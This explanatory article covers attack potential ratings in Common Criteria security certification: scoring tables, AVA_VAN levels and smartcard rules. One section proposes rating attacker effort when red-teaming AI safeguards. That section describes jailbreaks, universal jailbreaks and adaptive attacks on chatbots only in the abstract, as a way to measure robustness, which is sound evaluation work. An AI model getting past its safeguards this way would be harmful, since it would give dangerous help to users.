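# Attack potential ratings in security evaluation and their use for testing the robustness of AI systems

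## What an attack potential rating is and who uses it

An attack potential rating is a score for how much effort an attack on a product takes. When security laboratories test a product for certification, their evaluators try to break it. For each attack that works, they add up points for the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. The total falls into a band, from Basic to High and beyond, which determines whether the product passes. Products tested this way include passport chips, payment terminals and tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours.

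Evaluators score effort because nearly everything breaks if the attacker puts in enough of it. ETSI's *Methods and Protocols for Security* (2025), a specification from a European standards body, advises developers to assume that their system will be vulnerable even with every protection in place, since programmers make mistakes and some of the designers' assumptions turn out to be false. A penetration test, in which testers play the attacker, should therefore succeed if nobody limits it. So calling a product secure means very little without saying which attackers it is secure against.

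Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the evaluation manual behind these ratings, gives an example of a login whose security depends on how much time the attacker has. Users log in to a network with a number of four to six digits. No digit may repeat, and runs such as 76543 are not allowed. If a user picks only four digits, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, less 14 runs, which leaves 5,026. The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong guess, but the counter resets after five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, and needs about 42 hours on average. Someone with ten minutes at the keyboard gets ten guesses, a chance of about 0.2%, while someone with a free week is certain to get in, because trying every number takes 84 hours.

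### The parties to an evaluation

The Common Criteria is an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, under which laboratories evaluate the security of IT products. A laboratory tests one version of a product in one configuration, called the *target of evaluation*.

An evaluation involves three parties. The developer makes the product and supplies evidence about it, such as design documents. The developer also writes the *security target*, which sets out the threats the product should withstand and the security functions that counter them. The evaluation laboratory studies the evidence, attacks the product and reports what happened. The certification body (the manual's term is "evaluation authority") oversees the laboratory and issues the certificate. The three must be separate organisations so that no one can improperly influence the result. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing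 Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which established the European Union's scheme, also bars developers from assessing their own products.

Developers and laboratories both use attack potential. The developer has to consider who would plausibly attack the product and claim a matching level of resistance, which the laboratory then checks. Under the EU scheme, the certification body also has to judge whether the claimed level suits the risks of the product's intended use, which makes it harder to pass by claiming a low level.

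Buyers often take the certificate to mean more than it does. Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at Masaryk University, explains in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026) that the certificate covers the vendor's own claims and the process of checking them, not the security of the product in general.

### The five levels

The claimed level is written as AVA_VAN, the standard's code for vulnerability analysis, followed by a number from 1 to 5. EU law (EUR-Lex, 2025) defines an AVA_VAN level by how much work evaluators do to determine how well the target resists exploitation of its flaws in the setting where people will use it. The table shows the attacker that the Common Criteria manual assigns to each level and the evidence that ETSI lists for that level.

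| Level | The product must resist | Weaknesses may remain if they need | How evaluators search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Basic | Enhanced-Basic or more | Survey of public information |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | Enhanced-Basic or more | Unstructured analysis, with design documents |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | Moderate or more | Focused analysis, with part of the implementation (source code, for instance) |
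| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | High or more | Methodical analysis, with the whole implementation |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | Beyond High | Advanced methodical analysis, with the whole implementation |

Levels 1 and 2 assume the same attacker and differ only in how thoroughly the evaluators search for vulnerabilities. The search also becomes more thorough at higher levels, though this is less obvious. From level 3, evaluators must search conference papers and university theses, whereas at levels 1 and 2 they need to know only what appears in security bulletins and mailing lists. A pass at a higher level therefore reflects both a stronger assumed attacker and a more thorough search.

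The third column may surprise a buyer, because a certified product can have weaknesses that the laboratory and the developer both know about, as long as exploiting them requires a higher attack potential than the named attacker has. Evaluators may also set aside a weakness because of the product's surroundings, for example if guards would catch the attacker before the attack was finished. This reasoning doesn't apply to a product that people can reach over a network.

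### The cheapest attack decides

What evaluators score is an *attack path*, the full sequence of steps from first access to a compromised asset. If several paths succeed, each gets its own score. Write *P(a)* for the score of path *a*, and *S* for the set of paths that succeed. The product's resistance is

*R* = min *P(a)*, over all *a* in *S*,

and the product passes only if *R* lies above the band of the attacker that its level names.

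Evaluators don't average ratings across attacks, so a product can resist thirty attacks and still fail because of one more that is easy enough. In the manual's example, an attack in the High band defeats a product claiming AVA_VAN.5. The evaluators conclude that the product resists only a Moderate attacker, so it fails, although the same result would have satisfied AVA_VAN.4. Combinations of weaknesses also matter, because one weakness can make another easier to exploit, and several flaws that each look difficult to exploit may be easy to exploit together.

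This seems the right rule for security, because a real attacker can take the easiest route. But evaluators can take the minimum only over the attacks they have found. Scoring errors aside, the *R* they report is therefore an upper limit on the true *R*, which is lower if they missed an easier attack.

A 2024 analysis by Bakhtina's team found that about 6 in 10 of the vulnerabilities it matched to certified products, excluding smartcards, became public after the certification date. A late discovery refutes a certificate only if the attack falls within the band that the product claimed to resist, and the figure does not show how many did. It does show how much remains for others to find after the laboratory has finished. Even attacks that the evaluators did find can become easier to carry out. ETSI warns that attackers refine and share their methods, so a system that resisted a High attacker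 at launch may in time resist only a Basic one.

### From the 1999 manual to the EU scheme

The general table in the current manual has one column of points and combines the time to find an attack and the time to carry it out into a single figure. Earlier evaluators scored the two separately, using Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (1999), which its editors annotated with changes up to the end of 2003. For each of five factors, they chose one value for *identification*, the work of finding an attack and showing once that it succeeds, and another for *exploitation*, the work of repeating it on another copy of the product from written instructions. They then added the ten values. The editors justified the split with two examples, which are harder to tell apart when time is a single figure. One weakness takes an expert months to uncover, but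 a simple method for exploiting it then appears on the internet. Another is common knowledge but takes enormous time and resources to exploit.

The pass-number login appears in both editions. It scores 11 points by the old table, which was enough for the lowest strength rating then, and 1 point by the new table, which is too few for any level. Neither the login nor the 42 hours changed between editions, so a score means little without knowing which edition of the table produced it.

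Meanwhile the smartcard industry had made its own table. Merle presented the second version in *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards* at a Common Criteria conference in 2006, on behalf of a group of chip and card vendors, software developers, laboratories and certification bodies. Researchers were attacking smartcards intensively, and the state of the art was moving fast. A powerful attack on a card was not necessarily costly, which is a problem for any method that equates danger with low cost. The group wanted laboratories to reach comparable results. Its table kept identification and exploitation in separate columns and added a factor for *open samples*, which are opened or weakened copies of a product that a laboratory receives to speed up testing.

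EU law now draws on both lines of work. The 2024 regulation adopted all five AVA_VAN levels, and ETSI maps them to the assurance grades in the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Levels 1 and 2 correspond to "substantial", the grade for protection against attackers with limited skills and resources. Levels 3 to 5 correspond to "high", which covers attackers with significant skills and resources. Levels 4 and 5 are normally available only for product types that have a specific evaluation method. In practice, these are mostly smartcards and similar devices, and hardware inside a protective casing, such as payment terminals. A certificate should be valid for at most five years.

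The European Commission updated the scheme in December 2025 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025). Its list of documents for evaluators includes version 2 of the guidance on applying attack potential to smartcards. The amendment also covers reassessing an unchanged product when the threats to it have changed, after which the certification body can confirm or withdraw the certificate. Other laws have begun to use the levels. EU rules on digital identity wallets (EUR-Lex) call for a vulnerability analysis comparable to AVA_VAN.5 for the secure device that protects a wallet's cryptographic keys.

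### Success rates and attacker effort in AI testing

Developers of AI systems face a similar problem. They do not want a chatbot to help a user build a weapon, for instance, so they add *safeguards*: training that makes the model refuse, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring for misuse, and account controls. A *jailbreak* is an input or procedure that gets the system to do what its safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, while a *universal jailbreak* is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain. The threshold for "most" varies by study.

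Developers and outside evaluators use *red teams* to find jailbreaks before anyone else does. In general security work, a red team is a group that simulates an adversary, and ETSI defines it this way. In AI testing, the red team may also be a program that attacks the system automatically.

Testers usually report a success rate. They run a list of *n* attack prompts, count the *k* that get a harmful answer, and publish *k/n*. This rate is easy to produce, and anyone with the same list and model can check it. But it depends on the list as much as on the model, and it doesn't measure the effort and resources the attacker needed.

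An attack can have a low success rate and still take little effort. A single guess at the pass-number login works one time in 5,026, or about 0.02%. A model with that success rate for jailbreaks would look very secure, yet someone with no skill can get past the login in 42 hours on average. Similarly, if each try at a jailbreak works 1% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The success rate doesn't show whether 300 tries amount to much effort, because that depends on what each try requires and on whether the developer closes the attacker's account after the twentieth.

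The two measures can rank the same two models in opposite order. Suppose that, of 1,000 published attack prompts, 10 work on model A and 80 work on model B, so A looks eight times as safe. But A's developer had trained it to refuse the kind of prompts on the list. A red-teamer of ordinary skill, who changes approach each time the model refuses, finds a universal jailbreak for A in three hours. (Testers call such an attack *adaptive*, and one that they fix in advance, like the list, *static*.) B's 80 failures all involve the mildest requests, and an expert needs three weeks to find a universal jailbreak for it, so B is much stronger when measured by attacker effort.

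The ratings of A and B depend on what counts as a break. If a single harmful answer of any kind counts, both models fall in the lowest band, because anybody can attack even B in a minute by copying one of the 80 prompts. If the thing to protect is the whole range of dangerous help in the domain, only a universal jailbreak counts, and the two models get different ratings. In a Common Criteria evaluation, the security target settles this kind of question before the laboratory starts work. The testers of A and B would have to settle it themselves before sending the first prompt.

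## Scoring an attack with the general Common Criteria table

Once evaluators have found an attack on a product, they have to score its difficulty. Unless the certification body requires a different method, they use the general table in Annex B of the evaluation manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022). The score covers the effort of creating the attack and showing that it works on the product, including building any test equipment.

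A partial result doesn't count as an attack. If an experiment reveals a few bits of a secret key, the evaluators have to work out how an attacker would get the rest, perhaps by measuring some of the remaining bits and trying every combination of the others. They don't always have to carry out the whole attack, and can stop once they have clearly reached something the product should protect and a real attacker could do the rest. In many cases they only estimate what it would take to repeat the attack on another copy, and record their reasons. Sometimes they can only show that an attack works by completing it, and then they score the resources they actually used.

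### The five factors

*Elapsed time* is the total time an attacker needs to notice a possible weakness, develop a method and carry it out. Evaluators estimate it for the worst case.

*Expertise* means general knowledge of the technology and of ways to attack it. A layman has no particular expertise. A proficient person knows the security behaviour of this type of product, and an expert also knows the underlying algorithms, protocols and hardware, and the techniques for devising new attacks. Evaluators choose "multiple experts" only if separate steps of the attack need experts in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. A team of proficient people of any size is rated as proficient.

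*Knowledge of the target* means information about this particular product. Anyone can find public information, for instance on the internet. Restricted information is what the developer shares with other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement. Sensitive information stays within certain teams at the developer, and only a few individuals have critical information. The same kind of document can belong to different levels for different products. For example, the design of an open-source product is public, while another developer may guard its source code so closely that it counts as critical.

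*Window of opportunity* describes the access an attack requires. Long access makes detection more likely, and attacks that destroy the device require the attacker to obtain more copies. "Unlimited" means the attacker runs no risk of detection and can easily get enough copies. Access is "easy" if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies, "moderate" if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred copies, and "difficult" if it needs at least a month or at least a hundred copies. "None" means the attack cannot fit into the window, for example because it takes two weeks and the key changes every week.

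*Equipment* is standard if the attacker already has it or can easily get it, such as a debugger or a simple script from the internet. Specialised equipment takes some effort to acquire, such as power analysis tools, which measure a chip's electricity use to infer its secrets, or hundreds of PCs linked over the internet. Bespoke equipment is very expensive, hard to obtain because its distribution is controlled, or so unusual that it may have to be custom-made. Evaluators also rate equipment as bespoke if distinct steps of an attack need clearly different specialised test benches.

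| Factor | Steps and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; 1 week: 1; 2 weeks: 2; 1 month: 4; 2 months: 7; 3 months: 10; 4 months: 13; 5 months: 15; 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0; restricted: 3; sensitive: 7; critical: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10; none: the attack is not possible |
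| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

The score of an attack path *a* is the sum of the five values:

*P(a)* = *time* + *expertise* + *knowledge* + *window* + *equipment*.

If an attack is close to the boundary between two levels, evaluators can pick a value in between. An attack that uses up twenty copies of a device is moderate by definition, but evaluators could give it anything from 1 to 4 points. They could give 0 to 3 points for knowledge of a design that the developer adapted from a public one, depending on how much the changes matter.

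### From the total to a verdict

The total determines the band of the attack, and the band determines which AVA_VAN levels the product can still meet.

| Points | Attack potential needed | Attacker the product resists | Levels the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | No rating | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
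| 20–24 | High | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 |

The highest possible total is 57, but 25 points are enough for the top band. No single factor can bring an attack into the High band, because the most any factor contributes is 19 points, for an attack that takes more than six months. Such an attack would be only Moderate if a layman could carry it out with public information, unlimited access and standard equipment. If it required an expert instead, it would score 25 and reach the top band.

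Evaluators apply the two tables in this order:

1. They list the attack scenarios that are possible in the product's intended surroundings.
2. They analyse each scenario on paper and score it.
3. Where necessary, they run penetration tests to confirm or disprove the analysis.
4. They separate the scenarios that succeeded from those that failed.
5. They look up the band of each success and compare it with the level that the developer claimed.

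A single contradiction in the last step fails the product. Evaluators have to score every weakness that turns out to be exploitable, but they can leave other suspected weaknesses unscored when it is obvious whether the attack is within the assumed attacker's reach.

In the manual's example of a product that fails AVA_VAN.5, the successful attack scores 21 points. The manual doesn't break down this score, but one possible combination is an expert (6) with specialised equipment (4), sensitive information (7) and unlimited access (0), who needs a month (4). If the attack took two months and access were easy rather than unlimited, the total would be 25 and the product would pass. If instead the original attack needed only restricted information, the total would be 17 and the product would not even meet AVA_VAN.4.

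Developers can use the same tables to decide which level to claim. They score every attack that the product must withstand and take the highest total. If that total falls in the Moderate band, they can claim AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. The laboratory instead looks for the easiest attack that succeeds.

### Scoring the pass-number login

The login with 5,026 possible codes is a good test of the table because every fact about the attack is known, including its average time of about 42 hours.

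Most of the scoring is straightforward. Anyone can type numbers, so the attack requires only a layman's expertise (0). The attacker needs no inside information (0) and no equipment besides the terminal (0). The attack takes more than a day and less than a week (1), even if the attacker has to try every code.

The remaining factor is the window of opportunity. The manual's printed total of 1 is correct only if this factor adds 0 points. That could be justified as unlimited access, since nobody controls access to the terminals or how long people stay at them. But the accompanying text is based on "easy access", which is worth 1 point and makes the total 2. By the manual's own definition, access is easy only if the attack needs less than a day of it. An attack that takes 42 hours at a keyboard therefore requires moderate access, which is worth 4 points and makes the total 5.

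The login fails in all three cases, because a product fails at every level if an attack on it scores 9 points or less. Even the highest score is 5 points below the minimum for meeting AVA_VAN.1.

At the end of the example, the manual describes the attack potential as "not rated" because it falls below Basic, but the Basic band starts at 0, so nothing can fall below it. This is probably a confusion between the attack and the product. The attack requires Basic potential, while the product's resistance has no rating. The 2017 edition of the manual listed the resistance in a separate column, the third in the band table above. The 2022 edition dropped that column but kept the "not rated" sentence. ETSI still prints the column.

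The disagreement over access would affect the result if the login were stronger. Suppose the system required exactly six digits and kept its other rules. There would be 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 151,200 possibilities, or 151,190 after excluding the 10 runs. At 60 guesses an hour, the average attack would take about 1,260 hours, or a little over 52 days, which scores 7 points for time. If the evaluators consider access unlimited, the total is 7 and the login fails at every level. If they decide that the attacker needs access for more than a month, the window of opportunity is rated difficult, which adds 10 points. The total is then 17, which is enough for AVA_VAN.3.

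The two teams of evaluators would agree about the codes, the lockout and the 52 days, but not about whether anyone would notice a person guessing at a terminal for weeks. They might also disagree about whether to use the average time, since trying every code takes 105 days, which scores 13 points instead of 7. Evaluators using the table still have to make such judgments, but they must state them openly, one factor at a time.

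### How the factors trade against each other

ETSI calls this kind of scoring "weighted summation", with the weights built into the points. Each additional month adds 3 points between one month and four, and 2 points after that, so the points rise almost linearly with time. Requiring an expert instead of a layman adds 6 points, about as much as two extra months. Sensitive information and bespoke equipment each add 7.

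Common Criteria acknowledges that the factors are not independent and that attackers can often substitute one for another. An expert may be faster than a layman, and so may someone with better tools. Where such a choice exists, evaluators assume the less expensive combination for the work of repeating the attack. But an expert has to save a lot of time before the total goes down:

| Time a layman needs | Layman's total | An expert lowers the total only by finishing within | Expert's total |
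|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 17 | 3 months | 16 |
| 4 months | 13 | 1 month | 10 |
| 3 months | 10 | 2 weeks | 8 |
| 2 months | 7 | 1 day | 6 |
| 1 month | 4 | not possible | 6 or more |

These exchange rates probably do not match the trade-offs real attackers face. An expert who halves the time lowers the score of a six-month attack, but to lower the score of a two-month attack, the expert must be about sixty times as fast. The right rate also depends on the task. An expert at the pass-number terminal would save no time, because the lockout limits everybody to the same number of guesses. For reverse engineering a chip, a layman might never succeed, and then no combination with a lower score would be available.

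Adding points is also an unusual way to represent cost. An expert adds 6 points whether the work takes a day or a year, although a year of the expert's time costs far more. Adding would be sensible if the points were logarithms, because it would amount to multiplying the time by the price of the skill, but the time scale isn't logarithmic. Doubling the time adds 1 point when going from one week to two, 3 points from one month to two, and 6 points from two months to four. So it seems best to treat the total as a ranking of attacks, not an estimate of their cost. An attack worth 20 points is harder than one worth 10, but there's no reason to think it is twice as hard.

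The scale for time is coarse at both ends. An attack that takes seven months scores the same as one that takes seven years. Everything up to a day scores 0, so a jailbreak that takes three minutes would score the same as one that takes three hours.

A long attack can also earn points twice, once for the time it takes and again for the access it needs during that time. The attack on the six-digit login gets 7 points for the 52 days and possibly another 10 for access to a terminal during those days. Both are counted because some attacks need months of work elsewhere but only a brief visit to the product. The owner has little chance to notice such an attack, so it should score lower than one that keeps the attacker in view the whole time. But if no one is watching, the extra 10 points overstate the attack's difficulty.

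Expertise and equipment also tend to rise together, because people with little skill can usually do less with advanced equipment. The exception is when someone builds an easy-to-use attack tool and releases it free on the internet. In the 21-point example, a free tool that replaced both the expert and the specialised equipment would remove 10 points, before counting any time saved. The attack would drop from High to Enhanced-Basic without any change to the product.

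### Why motivation adds no points

Common Criteria describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but the table has no row for motivation. The manual gives different reasons for leaving it out, depending on what "motivation" means.

Motivation can mean how likely an attack is. Evaluators have no good way to turn motivation into a probability, except when an attack is imminent or nobody is interested. It can also mean the value of what the product protects, but that value is subjective and depends largely on the owner. Finally, it can mean how much skill and equipment an attacker is willing to use. A highly motivated attacker will probably acquire whatever the attack requires, but the table already has rows for skill and equipment.

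Motivation matters more before scoring starts. A developer who expects determined attackers has a reason to seek an evaluation and claim a higher level. People who write *protection profiles*, which set out the security requirements for a type of product, can quantify motivation if they know enough about where the product will be used.

Leaving motivation out of the sum seems right. An attack that takes an expert a month takes a month whether the key protects bus tickets or bank transfers. If motivation added points, the score would change with the value of the stolen goods, even though the attack was no easier or harder. However, a buyer can't tell from the score how likely an attack is. A 24-point attack on a bank may well be more likely than a 12-point attack on something nobody wants.

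### Unproven values and combined weaknesses

Common Criteria states that the values in both tables are "not mathematically proven". It calls them examples that may need adjusting to the technology and the setting, and refers evaluators to the certification body for guidance. For example, hundreds of linked PCs count as specialised equipment, but anyone with a credit card can now rent that much computing power in minutes, so an evaluator could reasonably call it standard and take 4 points off the attack's score.

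Some industries have their own tables. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes one for devices inside a protective casing in *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025). This table treats the number of samples and the window of opportunity as separate factors, whereas the general table combines them.

The general method has gained formal authority. The annex on vulnerability assessment is normative (binding) in ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the new edition of the manual's ISO counterpart. It was still informative (advisory) in the 2024 draft, whose contents appear in CEN's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). The new edition's list of main changes includes nothing that would give the point values a firmer basis.

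The basic model also has no factor for luck. If an attack depends on an unlikely coincidence, the evaluators can use that to justify a rating different from the one in the table. Where an attacker can try again, as at the pass-number terminal, a low chance of success adds to the time the attack takes.

A more serious gap is that the manual has no formula for rating combined weaknesses, even though it notes that they may merit a lower rating. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association that writes standards for secure devices, lists multi-part attacks as an open problem that evaluators do "not really" consider. The practical solution is to score each combination from beginning to end as its own attack scenario.

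When an attack combines flaws, its total is usually less than the sum of their separate scores. The times add up, but for expertise and knowledge the evaluators normally count only the highest level that any part of the attack requires. A second flaw can even lower the total. Suppose the product in the 21-point example claims AVA_VAN.4, which it would meet if that attack were the only one. It also has a flaw that lets the same expert read the sensitive design information from the product, and the whole attack still takes no more than a month. The expert now needs only public information to start, so the attack loses its 7 points for knowledge. Its total falls to 14, which is in the Moderate band, and the product fails. Evaluators would wrongly pass it if they dismissed the second flaw because it exposed only design documents.

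## Scoring an attack on a smartcard in two phases

Evaluators of smartcards and similar devices use their own table instead of the general one. It still has one column of points for identification (finding the attack and showing once that it works) and a second for exploitation (repeating it on another card). They add up each column and then add the two results:

*P(a)* = *I(a)* + *E(a)*,

where *I(a)* is the identification score of attack path *a* and *E(a)* is its exploitation score.

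The table comes from ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). The agency uses two columns because organisations relying on the certificates need the distinction to manage their risks. A bank that issues cards wants to know how much effort an attack takes to develop, and how much it takes once the instructions are on the internet. Someone who wants to clone *N* cards develops the attack once and repeats it *N* times, so for large *N* nearly all the effort goes into exploitation.

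ENISA nevertheless adds the two scores, because a complete attack consists of both phases. The sum includes exploitation only once, so it is a poor estimate of the effort needed to attack thousands of cards. Evaluators record the two scores separately in their report, where the certification body can see them.

### Which version applies

Version 2 of the document, dated February 2025, is current. The European Cybersecurity Certification Group, a body of national authorities, endorsed it in March 2025. The European Commission then added it to the EU scheme through the December 2025 regulation, which came into force on 29 December. Version 2 applies to every certification, reassessment and re-evaluation that began on or after that date, but laboratories could finish evaluations already under way using an earlier version. Some copies still carry a notice calling the text a draft that is not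 yet binding, but the regulation has made that notice out of date.

ENISA's download page, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists version 2 as applicable and version 1.2 as archived, with nothing newer. *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a set of May 2026 slides from the industry group GlobalPlatform, gives the ENISA document as the method for rating attacks. Version 2 has the same points and bands as the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), the expert text on which ENISA based it.

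### The table and its bands

| Factor | Step | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Less than 1 hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Less than 1 day | 1 | 3 |
| | Less than 1 week | 2 | 4 |
| | Less than 1 month | 3 | 6 |
| | More than 1 month | 5 | 8 |
| | More than 4 months | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
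| Knowledge of the target | Public | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical (teams with a strict need for it) | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ (a few individuals) | 9 | Not practical |
| Samples of the target | Fewer than 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Fewer than 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Fewer than 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | More than 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
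| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples or samples with known secrets | Public or not required | 0 | Not allowed |
| | Restricted | 2 | Not allowed |
| | Sensitive | 5 | Not allowed |
| | Critical | 9 | Not allowed |

Time, samples and equipment earn more points in exploitation than in identification, while expertise and knowledge earn the same or fewer. This is probably because an attacker must spend time and use up samples again for each new card, whereas an expert can write down an insight once for everyone to use.

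Evaluators may use the "more than four months" row only if they can extrapolate the time from measurements or analysis. An evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months on a product, and ENISA does not accept intuition or a lucky success as grounds for claiming that an attack would take longer.

The total falls into one of five bands. The bands in this table are named for the attacker the product *resists*, whereas those in the general table are named for the attack potential an attack *requires*. The third column below adds the AVA_VAN levels that correspond to each band.

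| Total points | The product resists | Levels the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 31 or more | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 |

If any factor is rated "not practical", the attack would be useless to an attacker. Evaluators then stop adding up points and rate the product as resisting attackers with High attack potential on that path.

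Because only the sum counts, a card can pass level 5 even if the attack is easy to repeat. Suppose that finding an attack takes more than a month, several experts, critical+ information and bespoke equipment, which scores 5 + 7 + 9 + 5 = 26 points. The experts' instructions then allow a layman to break another card within a day using standard equipment, which adds 3 + 2 = 5. The total is 31, so the card passes. The certification body might reach a different result if it reassessed the card after the instructions became public, but a buyer cannot tell from the first certificate how much the card's security depends on keeping them secret.

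### What the first attacker passes on

Identification ends with a *script*, a step-by-step description of the attack. ENISA assumes that a different attacker then uses the script to carry out the exploitation. For example, an attack might disturb a chip with a pulse of light during a calculation. The first attacker may have to reverse engineer the chip to find the right spot and moment for the pulse. The script contains both, so the second attacker only has to measure time.

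An expert can invent attacks or adapt complicated ones to a new target. A proficient person can follow an existing procedure and adjust settings as a manual describes. An attack therefore often requires an expert in the identification phase but only a proficient person in the exploitation phase. However, some procedures are so hard to carry out that even following a complete script requires an expert.

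Knowledge also passes to the second attacker, so information that the first attacker needed does not count again in exploitation. ENISA says it would be unusual for the second attacker to need sensitive or critical information. Evaluators can score complex software that the first attacker wrote as bespoke equipment, or as the time and expertise that went into writing it, but they must not count it again in exploitation.

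This assumes that the first attacker shares everything. ENISA calls this the worst case and acknowledges that rival criminal organisations might keep a profitable attack to themselves. The assumption still seems right for a certificate that lasts up to five years, because the card issuer cannot control whether a script leaks.

The laboratory must also avoid scoring an attack too low because procedures from earlier evaluations make it quick for its own staff. The score should reflect the difficulty for people outside the laboratory, unless they have access to the procedures too. But for a new technique that has become well known, the certification body sets a date after which evaluators no longer award points for the time and expertise that went into inventing it.

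#### One secret that opens every card

If every card contains the same master key and the first attacker extracts it, the script includes the key. A second attacker then has nothing left to do, so exploitation generally scores 0. In ENISA's example, an attacker reads and unscrambles a master key from a chip's permanent memory during identification.

This rule makes it very hard for a card with a shared key to pass level 5. Excluding open samples and extra points for packaging, the identification column adds up to at most 6 + 7 + 9 + 3 + 7 = 32 points. A successful attack would have to score nearly the maximum on every factor to reach 31. If each card has its own key, the same attack can also earn points in the second column, because the attacker has to start again with every card.

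### Samples instead of a window of opportunity

In the general table, the score for the window of opportunity can depend on whether anyone would notice the attacker at work. Smartcard attackers rarely face that risk, because they can buy or steal a card and work on it at home for as long as necessary. The smartcard table therefore bases the score on the number of sample cards the attack requires.

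An attack may require many samples because it works on only some cards, destroys cards before it succeeds, or combines information from several of them. Developers can claim the chip's packaging as part of its protection. If removing the packaging carries a high risk of ruining the chip, evaluators add 1 point for identification and 2 for exploitation. If removing it requires several experts and rare custom-made tools, they add 2 and 4.

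There is a limit to how many samples an attacker could plausibly get. If the developer expects to make *n* units, the number of samples becomes "not practical" at

- the lower of 2,000 and *n* / (1 + (log *n*)²) for identification
- the lower of 500 and *n* / (1 + (log *n*)³) for exploitation

with the results rounded down and logarithms to base 10. For 20,000 units, log *n* is about 4.301. Its square is 18.499 and its cube is 79.564, so

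20,000 / 19.499 ≈ 1,025.7 and 20,000 / 80.564 ≈ 248.3.

The limits are therefore 1,025 samples for identification and 248 for exploitation. If an attack uses up 300 cards in each phase, identification is still possible and earns 3 points for samples. But exploitation exceeds its limit, so repeating the attack is not practical and the product resists attackers with High attack potential on this path.

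The limits rise more slowly than production. For a run of 1,000 units they are 100 and 35, or 10% and 3.5% of the cards. Above about 53,000 units, both fixed limits apply, and for a million cards they amount to 0.2% and 0.05%. An attack for which every attacker needs 600 samples is therefore "not practical" even if millions of cards are in circulation. This rating seems generous to the developer of a cheap card that anyone can buy in bulk.

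#### When an attack takes too long to be useful

There is no such formula for time. An attack is "not practical" if it takes too long to be useful, and ENISA gives two cases to show how much this depends on the scenario. In the first, an online system gives each card its own keys and deactivates them within days after someone reports the card lost, so an attack that takes a week is too slow. In the second, the card holds keys for the whole system, which a thief could use for fraud even after the issuer blocks the stolen card. An attack on these keys may be worthwhile even if it takes a year.

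If evaluators need a general figure, ENISA suggests three to five years, after which issuers normally replace a generation of cards, but it recommends deciding separately for each scenario. The choice matters because a week-long attack scores 4 to 6 points for time in exploitation if it is considered practical. If it isn't, the card gets the highest rating on that path, whatever the other factors are.

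### Open samples and samples with known secrets

A laboratory has a few months for work that real attackers could spend years on. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at level 5, and one to three for a product built on an already certified chip. To save time, the developer can supply samples that are easier to attack than the product on sale.

An *open sample* lets the evaluators run their own test software or switch off some of the protections. For attacks with light, they can scan the chip for weak spots without triggering a defence that would permanently disable it, then try the best spots on the real product. A *sample with known secrets* keeps all protections on, but the evaluators choose or know a secret such as the key. They can immediately check whether an attack has recovered the right values, or stop after recovering part of the key and estimate how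 long the rest would take.

Real attackers might also get such samples through theft or an insider's help. The points depend on how closely the developer guards the samples. Samples that any customer can have under a non-disclosure agreement are "restricted" and score 2. "Sensitive" samples, which go only to organisations that need them and can store them securely, score 5. "Critical" samples score 9 and never leave the developer, except on loan to the laboratory for the evaluation, which doesn't lower their rating.

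Evaluators then calculate the score twice. One calculation estimates what the attack would require without the special samples. The other uses the effort the laboratory spent, plus the points for the samples. The lower total normally counts, since a real attacker could choose the easier route.

Suppose, for example, that evaluators use a sensitive open sample to develop an attack with light, and that exploitation scores 9 points either way.

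| Factor in identification | Without the open sample | With the open sample |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | More than 1 month: 5 | Less than 1 month: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Expert: 5 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: 2 | Restricted: 2 |
| Samples | Fewer than 100: 2 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 3 |
| Open sample | Not required: 0 | Sensitive: 5 |
| Identification score | 17 | 18 |
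| Total with exploitation | 26 | 27 |

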